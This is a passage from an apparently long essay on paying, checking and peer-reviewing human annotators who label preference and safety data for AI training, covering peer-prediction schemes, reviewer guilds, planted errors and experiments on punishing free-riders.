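Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a payment rule to encourage effort. Earlier methods mostly aimed to get people to report what they had seen, but an annotator who hasn't read the item has nothing to report. Because each annotator labels many items, the rule can pay a bonus if two annotators agree on the same item and subtract a penalty if one annotator's label for that item matches the other's label for a different item. Annotators who have read the items should agree more often on the same item than across items.

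If the bonus and penalty in the earlier example are 10 cents each, and each answer is right equally often, two annotators who always choose the first answer collect the bonus and pay the penalty every time, so they earn nothing beyond their base pay. Two who guess also earn nothing extra on average. Two who work collect an average of 8.2 cents and lose 5, which leaves 1.2 cents after the cost of effort. Honest work now pays best, and annotators gain nothing by agreeing to choose the first answer.

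But an annotator whose peer guesses still gains nothing by working, so working is worthwhile only if the peer works with probability above 62.5 per cent, as before. Raising both the bonus and the penalty to 30 cents would lower the threshold to 21 per cent. The buyer can therefore pay to reduce how much trust annotators need, but no payment, however large, will persuade someone to work if they are certain that the others are guessing.

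### Adapting the method to preferences

The bonus and penalty work if the items are interchangeable, but comparisons between AI answers are linked. Someone who prefers answer A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses these links. One annotator compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first prefers A, then A is probably strong and B weak, so the second is more likely than the third to choose C. The first annotator earns a bonus for matching the second, meaning that both choose the first-named answer in their comparison or neither does, and is penalised for matching the third.

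Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same rule pays more. They checked the method on 249 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. With these rankings, more than 75 per cent of the people would have received positive payments, compared with only about half when the researchers replaced everyone's choices with random ones. Someone who answered at random while the rest were honest would also have tended to earn less.

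Nobody received these payments, so the test shows that they come out as intended when calculated from real preferences, but not that people respond to them. The 249 women were also a fairly uniform group, aged 30 to 49 and mostly raised in the same parts of Japan, although Chen and colleagues report that the method also worked in more varied groups. The model assumes that annotators care only about money and leaves out the effort that labelling takes, so it doesn't address the guessing equilibrium.

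### Starting from a few checked labels

In *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2017), de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues remove the guessing equilibrium by anchoring the comparisons to a supervisor's labels. They arrange annotators in layers beneath the supervisor, who relabels some of the top layer's items. Each annotator in the top layer also shares an item with each annotator assigned to them in the layer below, and the same pattern continues down the layers. If two labels for the same item differ, the lower annotator receives a penalty.

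Annotators in the top layer work carefully because the supervisor may check them. Those in the second layer know this and expect their labels to be compared with careful ones, so they work carefully too, and the same reasoning applies down to the bottom layer. In the agreement game above, p would be 1 at every level. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that careful work is the only equilibrium if the penalty is large enough. The supervisor's workload stays the same as the crowd grows, whereas checking annotators directly takes work in proportion to their number. The only thing annotators have to know in advance is which layer they are in.

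This design solves the problem of trust in theory, but an annotator in the fifth layer must still believe that the four layers above have followed the argument. De Alfaro and colleagues also designed it for tasks with an objective answer, or at least a correct grade, so it would suit safety labels for clear rule violations better than preferences between two decent poems.

### How people responded to peer prediction

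Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction payment. They told workers recruited on Mechanical Turk a Halloween story in which a group of children visits one of two houses, chosen at random. One house gives out M&M's 20 per cent of the time and gummy bears otherwise, and the other gives out M&M's 70 per cent of the time. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays according to what all the children say. The instructions made clear that a child could claim either sweet.

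The sweet stands for an annotator's honest judgement, and the claim for the label. Players stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward. In all, 1,988 people played 861 games under five pay rules. Under four of these, a player's reward depended on the other players' claims:

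| Pay rule | Reward per round if all make the same claim | Expected reward if all are honest | Games that settled on uninformative claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M&M's pay more than gummy bears | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | 46% | 5% or fewer |
| Both pay the same | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% | Under 4% |
| One player gains by breaking ranks | $0.80 | $0.90 | Under 5% | None |
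| Identical claims pay badly | $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% | None |

Under the first rule, players learned to claim M&M's whatever they had received. Under the second, many groups settled on claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common. In the exit survey, players said they had done this on purpose. The last two rules stopped nearly all groups from settling on a fixed claim, but didn't make players honest. Under the third rule, players in a further 11 per cent of games seemed to be making claims at random.

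Under the fifth rule, each player played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes about as much effort as strategic play.

The players already knew which sweet they had, so telling the truth took no effort. An annotator has to read two long answers to form an honest judgement, and flat pay gives no reason to read them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that paying people by comparison can make them less honest, but it doesn't show that flat pay would produce careful labels. The players on flat pay also saw nobody else's claims, which may explain part of the difference.

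Coordination was easier in this setting than it would be in a large annotation project, where people are rarely grouped with the same two or three colleagues on successive items. Still, the players coordinated without talking to each other. A supplier that showed annotators how often each answer won the vote would give them information similar to what the players had.

Results for Prelec's truth serum are more encouraging, though they concern other tasks. Gao and colleagues describe an anonymous survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the truth serum was used. They also cite a 2011 experiment on content analysis by Shaw and others, who described the truth serum to online workers as one of several incentives. Workers were more accurate when they had to think about their peers' responses and also had money at stake, although accuracy varied considerably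 with the difficulty of the task. Thinking about other people's answers may have made these workers read more closely, regardless of the payment formula.

### A test on preference labels

Zhang and colleagues tested how well several scoring methods detect cheating on 10,461 preference questions. Two ordinary annotators and two experts, all recruited on Prolific, had answered each question. Zhang and colleagues replaced some of these annotators with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied every label from GPT-4, others answered at random, and the rest mostly gave the most common answer in the data set. They ran the same test on 3,459 social media comments that five workers each had labelled as toxic or not.

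Their own method, an extension of the bonus and penalty, requires the buyer to have a chatbot label the items too. It then compares how often two annotators' labels match on the same item with how often they match across two different items that the chatbot labelled the same. Annotators who copy the chatbot agree about equally often in both cases and score close to zero. Those who read the items agree more often on the same item, because they notice things the chatbot's label doesn't capture.

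The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a real annotator above a simulated cheat, so tossing a coin would score 0.5.

| Method | Preference questions | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Agreement on the same item minus agreement across items | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Dawid and Skene's weighting | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Plain agreement did worst on both tasks. In the worst tenth of trials on the preference questions, the first three methods scored 0.43 or less, so they ranked honest annotators below cheats more often than not, while the new method scored 0.77. Part of the reason is that GPT-4's preferences initially had more in common with an expert's than two experts' had with each other. A buyer who paid for agreement on these questions could have paid more to annotators who copied GPT-4 than to experts.

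The new method works best if the buyer happens to use the same chatbot as the cheats. With a different one, more of the suspicious agreement between the cheats' labels remains. Dawid and Skene's method often does better when the only cheats are those who guess or repeat the common answer. The study also tested detection rather than incentives, since simulated cheats can't respond to a change in the pay rule. A good detection score on this data also doesn't show how annotators would behave if they distrusted one another.

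In more recent work, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to language models' answers instead of human annotators' labels, to evaluate and train the models on questions too hard for the available supervisors.

### The honest minority

The agreement calculations so far assume that each item has a right answer. When careful annotators honestly disagree, paying them for agreement penalises them for their taste.

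Suppose 70 per cent of careful people prefer answer A and 30 per cent prefer B, and the buyer pays 10 cents for matching a random careful peer. If reading both answers takes effort worth 2 cents, an annotator who reads them and honestly chooses B can expect 3 cents, or 1 cent after effort. One who honestly chooses A can expect 7 cents, or 5 after effort. Someone who guesses at random without reading can also expect 5 cents, more than the careful dissenter. A dissenter who knows what most people think can earn 4 cents more by choosing A.

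If five in six dissenters did this, 95 per cent of the labels would favour A. Two annotators would then agree about 90 per cent of the time instead of 58 per cent, making the data look much more reliable. A reward model trained on it with the Bradley–Terry formula would put A ahead by 2.9 points instead of 0.8. It would learn that nearly everyone prefers A, even though three in ten people prefer the other answer.

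Prelec's scoring is meant to protect such dissenters. If people predict on average that 20 per cent will choose B, and 30 per cent do, then B is more common than expected and scores well, even though most people chose A. But for every item, annotators would have to predict what others will choose as well as make their own choice, which is a lot to ask of someone who labels hundreds a week. The payment that Chen and colleagues designed is less safe for dissenters. In their example, a buyer of new gadgets is paid in a way that depends on two people who value stability and low prices. If tastes are that polarised, the gadget buyer may earn more by lying.

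Dissent is just as hard to tell from carelessness in safety labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some of annotators' responses express no real opinion, and that developers should identify these before combining responses. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. On those 18.6 per cent of prompts, paying annotators for agreeing with the original majority would have denied the reward to most of the more consistent annotators.

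A careful annotator thus has a good reason to object to being paid for agreement, even if they trust their colleagues and don't want to do less work. They needn't object to a self-consistency check, which they can pass even when no one else agrees with them.

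## Peer review among annotators

A reviewer who reads a colleague's work can recognise a good reason for an unusual judgement, which isn't possible by only counting matching answers. If an annotator explains that a harmless-looking prompt contains a coded threat, the reviewer may accept the label even though everyone else missed the code. But the reviewer has to make the effort to read the prompt and consider the explanation. Peer review between strangers is therefore the most direct test of the conjecture's third premise, that annotators who work in isolation won't hold one another to a standard.

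### Second-order free-riding

If an annotator on a large project notices that a colleague is guessing, reporting it takes time and may start a quarrel, while the whole workforce shares any gain in reputation. Olson's reasoning therefore predicts second-order free-riding, in which everyone leaves the reporting to somebody else. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, points out that anyone who rewards or punishes others for the sake of a common good is also providing a common good, and that Olson neglected to ask why people would do so.

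Frohlich and Oppenheimer had earlier dismissed selective incentives on these grounds. If it is irrational to contribute, they argued, it is also irrational to spend one's own resources on making others contribute. Oliver replies that the two decisions can have different costs and effects. In a simplified version of her condition, enforcing a standard pays if

d × g > U,

where d is the number of extra people who contribute as a result, g is what each of their contributions is worth to the enforcer, and U is the cost of enforcing.

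An annotator can gain by getting colleagues to work carefully, even when the annotator would lose by working carefully alone. Suppose an hour of careful labelling takes $1 worth of extra effort and adds $20 to the future earnings of a workforce of 1,000, who share it equally. The careful annotator gets back 2 cents, a net loss of 98 cents. But if the annotator put the same effort into a warning that made 60 colleagues careful for an hour, the annotator would get back $1.20, a net gain of 20 cents.

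Peer review seldom has this kind of leverage, because a reviewer usually deals with one person's work at a time. If a review takes 50 cents' worth of effort and makes one colleague careful for an hour, the reviewer still gets back only 2 cents. Olson's logic predicts that annotators will review carelessly, or not at all, unless someone pays for the reviews and checks them. A paid reviewer who approves everything without reading it is shirking, just like an annotator who guesses.

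Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, is more optimistic about enforcement. He finds that cooperation in enforcing a standard can be surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in meeting it, and suggests that hypocrisy may help collective action start. The machinists who skipped union meetings but were dissatisfied with attendance were hypocrites of this kind.

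People who know one another can also put pressure on those who fail to enforce the rules. Mathew (2017), in *How the Second-Order Free Rider Problem Is Solved in a Small-Scale Society*, studied the Turkana of Kenya, who rely on informal punishment by peers to keep people taking part in dangerous warfare with other groups. When she described hypothetical cases to them, they disapproved of people who failed to punish shirkers or who punished irresponsibly. Annotators who don't know who reviews whose work can't pressure lax reviewers in this way, so isolation removes one source of pressure that a platform has to replace.

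### Strangers judging strangers

In *Wielding Peer Effects in Online Production* (2018), Horton and Zeckhauser tested whether people would hold strangers to a standard. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk to label the contents of photographs, such as the foods in a meal. The workers never met or talked, and each could add as many labels as they liked for the same pay.

In one experiment, 167 workers labelled a photograph and then evaluated a stranger's labels for a different photograph. Some saw twelve specific labels and the rest saw a single generic one. All the workers recommended whether the employer should pay for the stranger's work, and divided a 9-cent bonus between themselves and the stranger.

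| Work the evaluator saw | Evaluators who recommended payment | Average bonus given to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| One generic label | 50% | 3.5 cents |
| Twelve specific labels | 92% | 4.9 cents |

The poor work did not affect the evaluators' pay, yet half of them recommended that the stranger go unpaid. This recommendation is stronger evidence of a concern for standards than the bonus, because it made no difference to what the evaluators earned. They kept any bonus money they withheld, so poor work may have given them an excuse to keep more.

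Reviewing in the experiment was quick and paid. Seeing that a label describes a photograph poorly takes a few seconds, whereas comparing two long chatbot answers can take many minutes. The researchers paid 40 cents for this task, 10 cents more than for a similar one without an evaluation. The result therefore doesn't show that strangers would do demanding reviews without pay.

The evaluators were also lenient: half of them would have approved payment to someone who had done almost no work. If the employer had required approval from two such evaluators, about 25 per cent of the very poor work would have passed, along with 84 per cent of the good work. Evaluators were about 5 percentage points less likely to recommend payment for each extra label they had produced themselves. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a project will get stricter reviews if it recruits reviewers from its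 most productive annotators.

Reviewing also changed how people worked afterwards. In another experiment, workers labelled one photograph, evaluated a stranger's work and then labelled a second photograph. Those who had seen 11 labels from the stranger gave the second photograph an average of 7.2 labels, compared with 5.0 for those who had seen two.

To rule out the possibility that workers had simply learned what the employer wanted, Horton and Zeckhauser told another group to produce exactly two labels per photograph, and repeated the instruction above each one. Among the 155 who complied at first, more than 90 per cent complied again after evaluating a stranger who had also given two labels. After evaluating one who had given 11, only about 70 per cent did, and nearly all the others added too many. Annotators who see a colleague go beyond the guidelines may do the same, which would be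 a problem for a buyer whose guidelines specify when to stop or how narrowly to define a harmful prompt.

High standards can also drive workers away. In the first experiment, which involved no peer evaluation, the employer showed workers a sample before they began. About 30 per cent of those who saw a sample with nine labels produced nothing, compared with 13 per cent of those who saw one with two. Average output was still higher in the nine-label group, at 4.6 labels compared with 2.6, counting those who left as zero. The people who left were avoiding extra effort for fixed pay, and they didn't need any opinion of their peers to do so.

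Horton and Zeckhauser conclude that peer effects depend more on whether workers can see one another's output than on whether they interact. The third premise is therefore too strong. Isolated annotators may have no conversation or friendship with their colleagues, but they can still review their colleagues' work, and seeing it seems to be enough for some people to apply a standard.

### Crowd Guilds

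These encounters lasted only minutes. In *Crowd Guilds*, Whiting, Gamage and colleagues (2016) ran a two-week field experiment in which reviews could affect a worker's standing. They recruited 300 people from Mechanical Turk to an experimental platform called Daemo and randomly assigned them to a guild or a control group.

Every guild member started at Level 1. The platform took a random sample of each member's tasks, removed the name and paid someone one level higher to review the work. The reviewer graded it on a four-point scale, from below the member's current level to good enough for two levels above it, and suggested improvements. Members moved up when the average of their ten latest reviews was high enough. Reviews were also sampled for review, and members of any level could judge them, so senior members took some risk if they graded unfairly. Because members didn't know which tasks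 a reviewer would see, they couldn't save their effort for those.

In the control group, people also assessed one another's work for pay, but the assessments had no consequences. There were no levels, and nobody saw the reviews of their own work. Both groups had a discussion forum. The researchers measured everyone's true accuracy with gold questions.

In the guild, the correlation between a worker's average rating and true accuracy was 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the control group it was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Whiting and colleagues conclude that guild ratings were more accurate. But finding a significant correlation in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ, so the two correlations need to be compared directly.

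That comparison depends on the size of each group, which the paper reports inconsistently. It lists 196 guild members across the four levels but elsewhere describes a guild of 104. These add up to 300, so 104 may be the size of the control group. The guild's 15,176 tasks, at an average of 87 per worker, imply about 174 members. If guilds made no difference, a gap this large between the correlations would still arise by chance about 10 to 18 per cent of the time with any plausible split, including an even one. The experiment therefore suggests that guild ratings were more accurate but doesn't establish it.

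Even in the guild, peer ratings predicted accuracy only weakly. With a correlation of 0.36, they accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation between workers. When Whiting and colleagues combined peer ratings with approval rates on Mechanical Turk, forum activity and other measures to predict accuracy across both groups, the measures together explained less than 4 per cent of the variation, though peer ratings were the only significant predictor. A buyer could use peer ratings to decide whose work to examine more closely, but they would be a poor basis for dismissing anyone.

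There is stronger evidence that guild members rated work less generously. Their average rating was 2.5, compared with 3.0 in the control group, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But guild members judged work relative to its author's level, and the control group had no levels, so the two averages may not measure quite the same thing. Guild members also wrote shorter and blunter comments, while control workers tended to apologise or admit that they might be wrong.

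Contact between workers doesn't seem to explain the better ratings, since both groups had a forum and people who used it more were no more accurate. Whiting and colleagues think reviewers were more discerning because their ratings determined other people's levels. If so, strangers who review one another anonymously can uphold a standard when their judgements have consequences. But the guild differed from the control group in several ways, including feedback and review by higher-ranked members, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

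### Objections from guild members

A few people whom Whiting and colleagues call "lone wolf" workers objected to the whole arrangement. They liked crowdwork because it gave them control over their own fate, and they criticised reviews and levels for taking that control away. They may have had good reasons even if their colleagues were competent and fair, since people who already do well on their own have something to lose when their reputation starts to depend on others.

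More often, members complained that they did not trust reviewers to act in the interests of the community. One worker wrote that people were "overly judgmental" to prove that they deserved to be in Level 2. Level 2 reviewers did have a motive to judge harshly, because the platform recommended higher pay for higher levels and they might expect to do better if fewer people could claim the same rank. By the end of the experiment, 151 of the 196 members were still at Level 1, although two weeks may not have been long enough for many promotions.

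Whiting and colleagues answer the complaint by pointing to the higher correlation with true accuracy. That doesn't settle the matter, because a correlation shows only whether reviewers put workers in roughly the right order. If every reviewer took half a point off every rating, the correlation would stay the same, but fewer workers would reach the average needed for promotion. A better test would compare workers who stayed at Level 1 with Level 2 workers of the same true accuracy.

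### Reviewers who compete with the people they review

In *HirePeer*, Kotturi, Kahng and colleagues studied a sharper conflict of interest. Their system lets applicants for the same freelance job rank one another, which saves the employer time but gives every applicant a reason to mark down rivals.

To measure this temptation, the researchers had 170 people on Mechanical Turk correct the spelling in a product review and then rank it among other reviews. Its true position, based on votes from Amazon customers, was sixth. Participants would earn a bonus of up to $5 if it finished in the top five in the combined ranking of all participants. Some also read a message about an impartial ranking method, in which nobody's judgements affect their own position.

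| Message to participants | Average position they gave their own review |
|---|---|
| No mention of an impartial method | 4.3 |
| The method prevents them from cheating | 4.4 |
| The method protects them from other workers' cheating | 5.0 |
| Their ranking won't affect the final position of their own item | 5.5 |

Without a message, people inflated their own position by about 30 per cent. When told that inflating it couldn't help them, they did so by only about 10 per cent, while a warning against cheating made almost no difference. So a supplier whose annotators compete for limited places should remove the reward for biased reviews and tell reviewers so plainly, rather than appeal to their honesty.

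A second experiment measured how much accuracy is lost by using an impartial method. Experienced workers wrote advice for newcomers to Mechanical Turk and then compared pairs of pieces by their competitors, with bonuses of up to $10 for the ten best pieces. When the researchers combined the comparisons in the ordinary way, the ranking scored 96.6 per cent for agreement with outside judges who had no stake in it. The best impartial method, used in a separate group, scored 88.8 per cent.

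The ordinary ranking was so accurate despite the conflict of interest partly because it pooled the judgements of many people, each with little influence on the result. The impartial method also has to discard about three-quarters of the comparisons. It divides the participants into two halves at random and uses a comparison only if the reviewer is in one half and both pieces come from the other, which has a one-in-four chance of happening.

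Participants in the impartial group were also less likely to believe that their effort affected their own ranking, and Kotturi and colleagues suspect that they took less care as a result. This would be another case of second-order free-riding, since self-interested reviewers whose reviews cannot help or harm them have no reason to lie but also no reason to read closely. Impartial reviewing therefore needs a separate reward for accuracy, such as a bonus for agreeing with an expert on a sample of the comparisons.

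When Kotturi and colleagues tried the system on a real freelance job, only five of the 11 applicants completed every stage. The five rated their own honesty and effort slightly higher than their competitors', but said they enjoyed the process and found the feedback useful. The six who didn't finish may have felt differently.

Competition for rank can also lead colleagues to discourage good work. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms*, a study of simulated groups published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2006, varied how much one member's reward reduced another's. In some conditions, members competing for rewards developed norms against contributing to the common good. Annotators might do this if the supplier promoted only the fastest tenth, since each person's extra effort would make promotion harder for the rest. Close contact would then help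 them enforce a slow pace, so isolation could protect the buyer. A supplier can avoid the problem by promoting everyone who reaches a fixed standard.

### Review and arbitration among volunteers

FamilySearch, a genealogy organisation, relies on volunteers to transcribe historical records and has checked their work in two ways. In arbitration, two volunteers transcribe the same record separately, and a third settles any differences. In peer review, one volunteer transcribes the record and another reviews the result. *Quality control mechanisms for crowdsourcing* (Hansen, Schone and colleagues, 2013) compared the two methods and found that peer review took significantly less time but was less accurate for some parts of a record.

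An example shows why this might happen. Suppose a transcription takes ten minutes and a review takes four, and each transcriber gets 5 per cent of the entries wrong. If a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors, 2 per cent of the entries remain wrong after 14 minutes of work. With arbitration, two people transcribe the entries independently and differ on nearly 10 per cent of them, provided they never make the same mistake. If the arbitrator settles nine in ten of these differences correctly, only about 1 per cent of the entries remain wrong, but the work takes 20 minutes plus the arbitrator's time.

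Arbitration is also better protected against second-order free-riding. A reviewer can approve a record without looking at it, and the approval will look the same as one from a reviewer who checked the record and found nothing wrong. A second transcriber who doesn't look at the record has nothing to enter, and nonsense entries will disagree with the first transcriber's. Similarly, the buyer of a safety label can either ask a second annotator "Is this label right?" or have the second annotator label the prompt without seeing the first answer.

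Arbitration still depends on having enough arbitrators. In 2013, FamilySearch's *The Key to Unlocking Their Stories* appealed for help with a backlog of nearly four million images, which held up the publication of some ten million names. Clearing it would benefit anyone who searched the records, so Olson would expect a shortage of arbitrators. But he would also expect a shortage of transcribers, who were unpaid too, and they had produced work faster than the arbitrators could review it. Arbitration may have been less enjoyable, or fewer people may have had the experience for it. FamilySearch has since required volunteers to transcribe 1,000 records before they can review.

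### Reviewer tiers on AI-training projects

AI-training projects usually make review a separate, paid role. For *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), annotators marked personal information in text, and only candidates who scored at least 85 per cent on quality could join. A quality team reviewed their work and kept a running score for each annotator, and quality managers added further checks. Some of those selected still reported that a prompt contained no personal information when it clearly did.

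The safety data set *Aegis2.0* (2025) relied on supervisors instead of colleagues to review labels. Two or three times a week, the project's leads re-examined at least 15 of every 100 prompts that three annotators had labelled, and sent back corrections with brief explanations. Annotators had a full working day between batches to correct their own labels, but were told not to look at anyone else's. This kept their judgements independent, but it also meant that they couldn't learn from colleagues' work or be influenced by it, as Horton and Zeckhauser's workers were.

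On OpenAI projects, some of which include more than ten thousand contractors, certain contractors review the others' work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal document with instructions for these reviewers. They look for signs that colleagues used AI, such as repetitive wording and very fast completion. They are not allowed to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation, or to use detection software, which the document calls unreliable. They are also not allowed to tell colleagues why they suspect them, since that would make cheating easier to hide.

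Secrecy makes it harder for honest annotators to defend themselves. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submissions come from a chatbot, and that reviewers catch 40 of these but also suspect 5 per cent of the honest ones. They would flag about 48 honest submissions along with the 40 from a chatbot. The instructions offer some protection, because they tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. Mercor, which employs some of the contractors, told Cox that it removes people once it has confirmed that they used AI. An annotator who has no wish to do less work might still object to a reviewer who can help end their job without giving a reason.

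In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) told annotators more about how reviewers judged them. The project needed detailed descriptions of short videos. A model drafted each description, an annotator wrote a critique of its errors, and the model used the critique to revise the draft. Reviewers promoted from among the best annotators then checked every critique and every revised description. Annotators could see the corrections and appeal to the managers. Annotators earned a bonus when the reviewer found no errors, and reviewers earned one for valid corrections.

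To measure the effect of the second check, Cen and colleagues trained the same model on critiques from before and after it. The model had to tell the revised description from the flawed draft, so guessing would be right half the time. It was right 73.1 per cent of the time when trained on the unreviewed critiques and 89.8 per cent when trained on the reviewed ones. The test descriptions had gone through the same review process as the reviewed critiques, which may have favoured the model trained on that set. The annotators were also far from typical, since the project chose the top 3 per cent of more than 600 applicants, all with experience in fields such as film-making, and gave them a month of paid training. The result shows that a second check by well-chosen people can be very valuable, but it doesn't show how much of the value came from the bonuses.

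### How to keep reviewers careful

A bonus for corrections gives reviewers too little reason to read closely when annotators make few errors. Suppose a reviewer earns $1 for each valid correction and values the effort of reading an item closely at 10 cents. If 20 per cent of items contain an error, close reading earns 20 cents per item on average and is worth the effort. If only 5 per cent do, it earns 5 cents, and a reviewer who cares only about money will stop reading closely. Annotators who notice this can take less care too, until errors become common enough for reviewers to start looking again.

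The buyer can break this cycle by planting errors in the work that reviewers see. If one item in ten contains a planted error, close reading earns at least 10 cents on average, however careful the annotators are. Planted errors also expose reviewers who approve everything. When 5 per cent of labels are wrong, a buyer who rechecks 20 items approved by such a reviewer will find no mistakes 36 per cent of the time, but if the buyer plants 20 errors, the reviewer will miss them all.

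Reviewers who earn money for corrections may also invent mistakes. Appeals help to prevent this if the person who hears them gains nothing from either outcome. In the guild, members of every level reviewed the reviews, but they could have been careless too. Cen and colleagues' managers had the final word, much like the supervisor at the top of the layers of annotators that de Alfaro and colleagues proposed. A project needs someone at the top, normally the buyer, who wants accurate labels for their own sake.

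Time spent on reviewing also has to be paid for. *Crowd Coach* (Chiang, Kasunic and Savage, 2018) summarises earlier research in which crowdworkers did better work after reviewing their peers, though some needed 25 per cent more time to write, read and digest the advice. For someone who earns $10 an hour from piece rates, that extra time would cut earnings to $8 an hour unless the buyer paid for it. The guild's design funds reviews with a 10 per cent charge on workers' earnings, on the expectation that promotion will raise their pay. Workers who are never promoted would pay the charge without that benefit, so they would have a financial reason to oppose the reviews.

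Anonymity protects reviewers from retaliation and stops them from favouring friends. It is easy to arrange among thousands of strangers, but in a core team of 20 or 30, people may recognise a colleague's writing. A small team can instead use reviewers from another project, or have a second annotator label the same item independently.

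## Whether people who distrust their peers oppose controls or want them

An annotator who thinks colleagues are guessing has a reason to want their work checked. Similarly, people who think their neighbours drop litter don't usually object to fines for littering. This counts against the conjecture's fourth premise, that annotators who distrust their peers will oppose checks on quality. The premise is more plausible if the annotator distrusts whoever does the checking.

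### Whom the annotator distrusts

Peer distrust can mean believing that colleagues guess, copy from chatbots or cheat. It can also mean distrusting the colleagues who review one's work, as some guild members did when they complained of harsh judgements. Only the second kind gives an annotator a reason to avoid review. Distrust of the company is different from both, and means believing that the buyer or platform will reject good work, withhold pay or change the rules without warning.

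A simple calculation shows how these beliefs can pull in opposite directions. A careful annotator gains from a check if

b × q > e × w + t.

Here q is the percentage of colleagues the annotator believes are careless, and b is what the annotator would gain per percentage point if the check removed them. On the other side, e is the chance that the check rejects the annotator's own good work, w is the pay at stake, and t is the value of the unpaid time the check takes. Suppose the annotator earns $200 a week and the check takes $5 worth of time. Suppose also that each percentage point of careless colleagues costs the annotator $1 a week, perhaps because they take tasks the annotator could have done.

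| Colleagues believed to be careless | Own good work expected to be rejected | Expected weekly gain from the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | −$2 |
| 20% | 1% | $13 |
| 20% | 10% | −$5 |
| 40% | 10% | $15 |

The annotator who trusts nearly everyone would rather do without the check, because it wastes time on a problem that hardly exists. The one who distrusts a fifth of the workforce wants the check, but no longer wants it if they believe that the buyer or the reviewers reject one good label in ten. The annotator in the last row distrusts everybody and still wants the check.

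The value of b depends on how the buyer pays. If each annotator earns a fixed sum per label and there is plenty of work, careless colleagues cost the others nothing, so an annotator's opinion of them shouldn't affect the choice. But in the earlier example of a shared batch, replacing one guesser in a team of five would raise each careful member's expected pay from about $28 to $96.

A careless annotator has a private reason to oppose a check, and that reason is stronger when the check works better. If people who cheat also tend to assume that others cheat, a survey could find that distrustful annotators dislike checks even if distrust doesn't cause the dislike.

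### Paying to punish free-riders

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi studied people's willingness to fund sanctions in an experiment published in 1986, and repeated it with North American participants in 1988. People in groups of four could keep their money or contribute it to the group. Some groups could also pay into a separate fund, which financed a penalty for the member who contributed least. Members who paid into the fund could still be penalized. The fund was itself a common good, since members who paid nothing into it still gained if the penalty made others contribute.

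Participants also answered a questionnaire about how much they trusted other people. In the original Japanese experiment, less trusting participants contributed less to the group than trusting ones when there was no penalty, but paid more to support the penalty. Yamagishi's explanation is that people may want everyone to cooperate but not expect others to do so voluntarily. Such people hold back their own contributions, but will pay for a rule that makes others contribute.

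The North American experiment used 48 groups, or 192 people, and reproduced the main findings. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese participants and cooperated more when there was no penalty. Yamagishi therefore expected them to spend less on the penalty, but found no such difference. The two countries differ in more than trust, so this result doesn't refute the link between distrust and demand for sanctions. But it suggests that a supplier with annotators in 77 countries shouldn't use national levels of trust to guess who will accept quality checks.

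One reason a distrustful person would pay for a penalty instead of keeping the money is that a penalty can affect people who are in no danger of receiving it. Shinada and Yamagishi (2007), in *Punishing free riders*, distinguish the direct effect of punishment, which makes free-riding less profitable, from an indirect effect on people who will cooperate if they expect others to.

The earlier example of ten people illustrates the indirect effect. The four conditional cooperators gave nothing when they distrusted one another, because each expected only three others to contribute. If a penalty makes the three habitual free-riders contribute, each of the four can expect six of the other nine to contribute. That is enough to persuade them, so all ten contribute. If the four had trusted one another from the start, they would have contributed anyway, and the penalty would have changed the behaviour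 of only three people instead of seven. A distrustful group can therefore gain more from a penalty than a trusting one, if its members believe the penalty will work.

These experiments contradict the fourth premise more directly than an opinion survey could, because participants spent money on a control that also applied to them. But the groups were small enough that one member's payment could noticeably change the penalty. An annotator among thousands might want checks just as much and still leave others to provide them. The workforce would then create too few checks of its own, but this free-riding gives no one a reason to resist the buyer's checks.

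### Why penalties work better where people trust one another

People who want a penalty may overestimate what it will achieve. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) combined 83 results from experiments with 7,361 participants in 18 societies to see whether punishment increases cooperation more where trust is low or where it is high. Penalties might be unnecessary in a trusting society because most people contribute anyway, or they might work best there because people share a norm against free-riding and expect one another to enforce it.

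In a typical version of these experiments, four players each receive 10 units of money and decide how many to put into a group fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.5 and divides it equally, so a player gets back 0.375 units for each unit they contribute. A player who keeps all 10 units is therefore 6.25 units better off than if they had contributed them. The players then see what the others gave, and each may pay one unit to take three away from another player. If all three of the others do this to a free-rider, the free-rider loses nine units and would have done better to contribute.

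On average, the option to punish raised contributions by 0.77 standard deviations, or 0.57 after correcting for studies that probably went unpublished because they found little or no effect. The effect was larger in societies where more people say that most people can be trusted. It was 1.12 in Denmark, which had the highest trust score, and 0.33 in Turkey, which had the lowest. In Russia, where trust was below average, the effect was close to zero.

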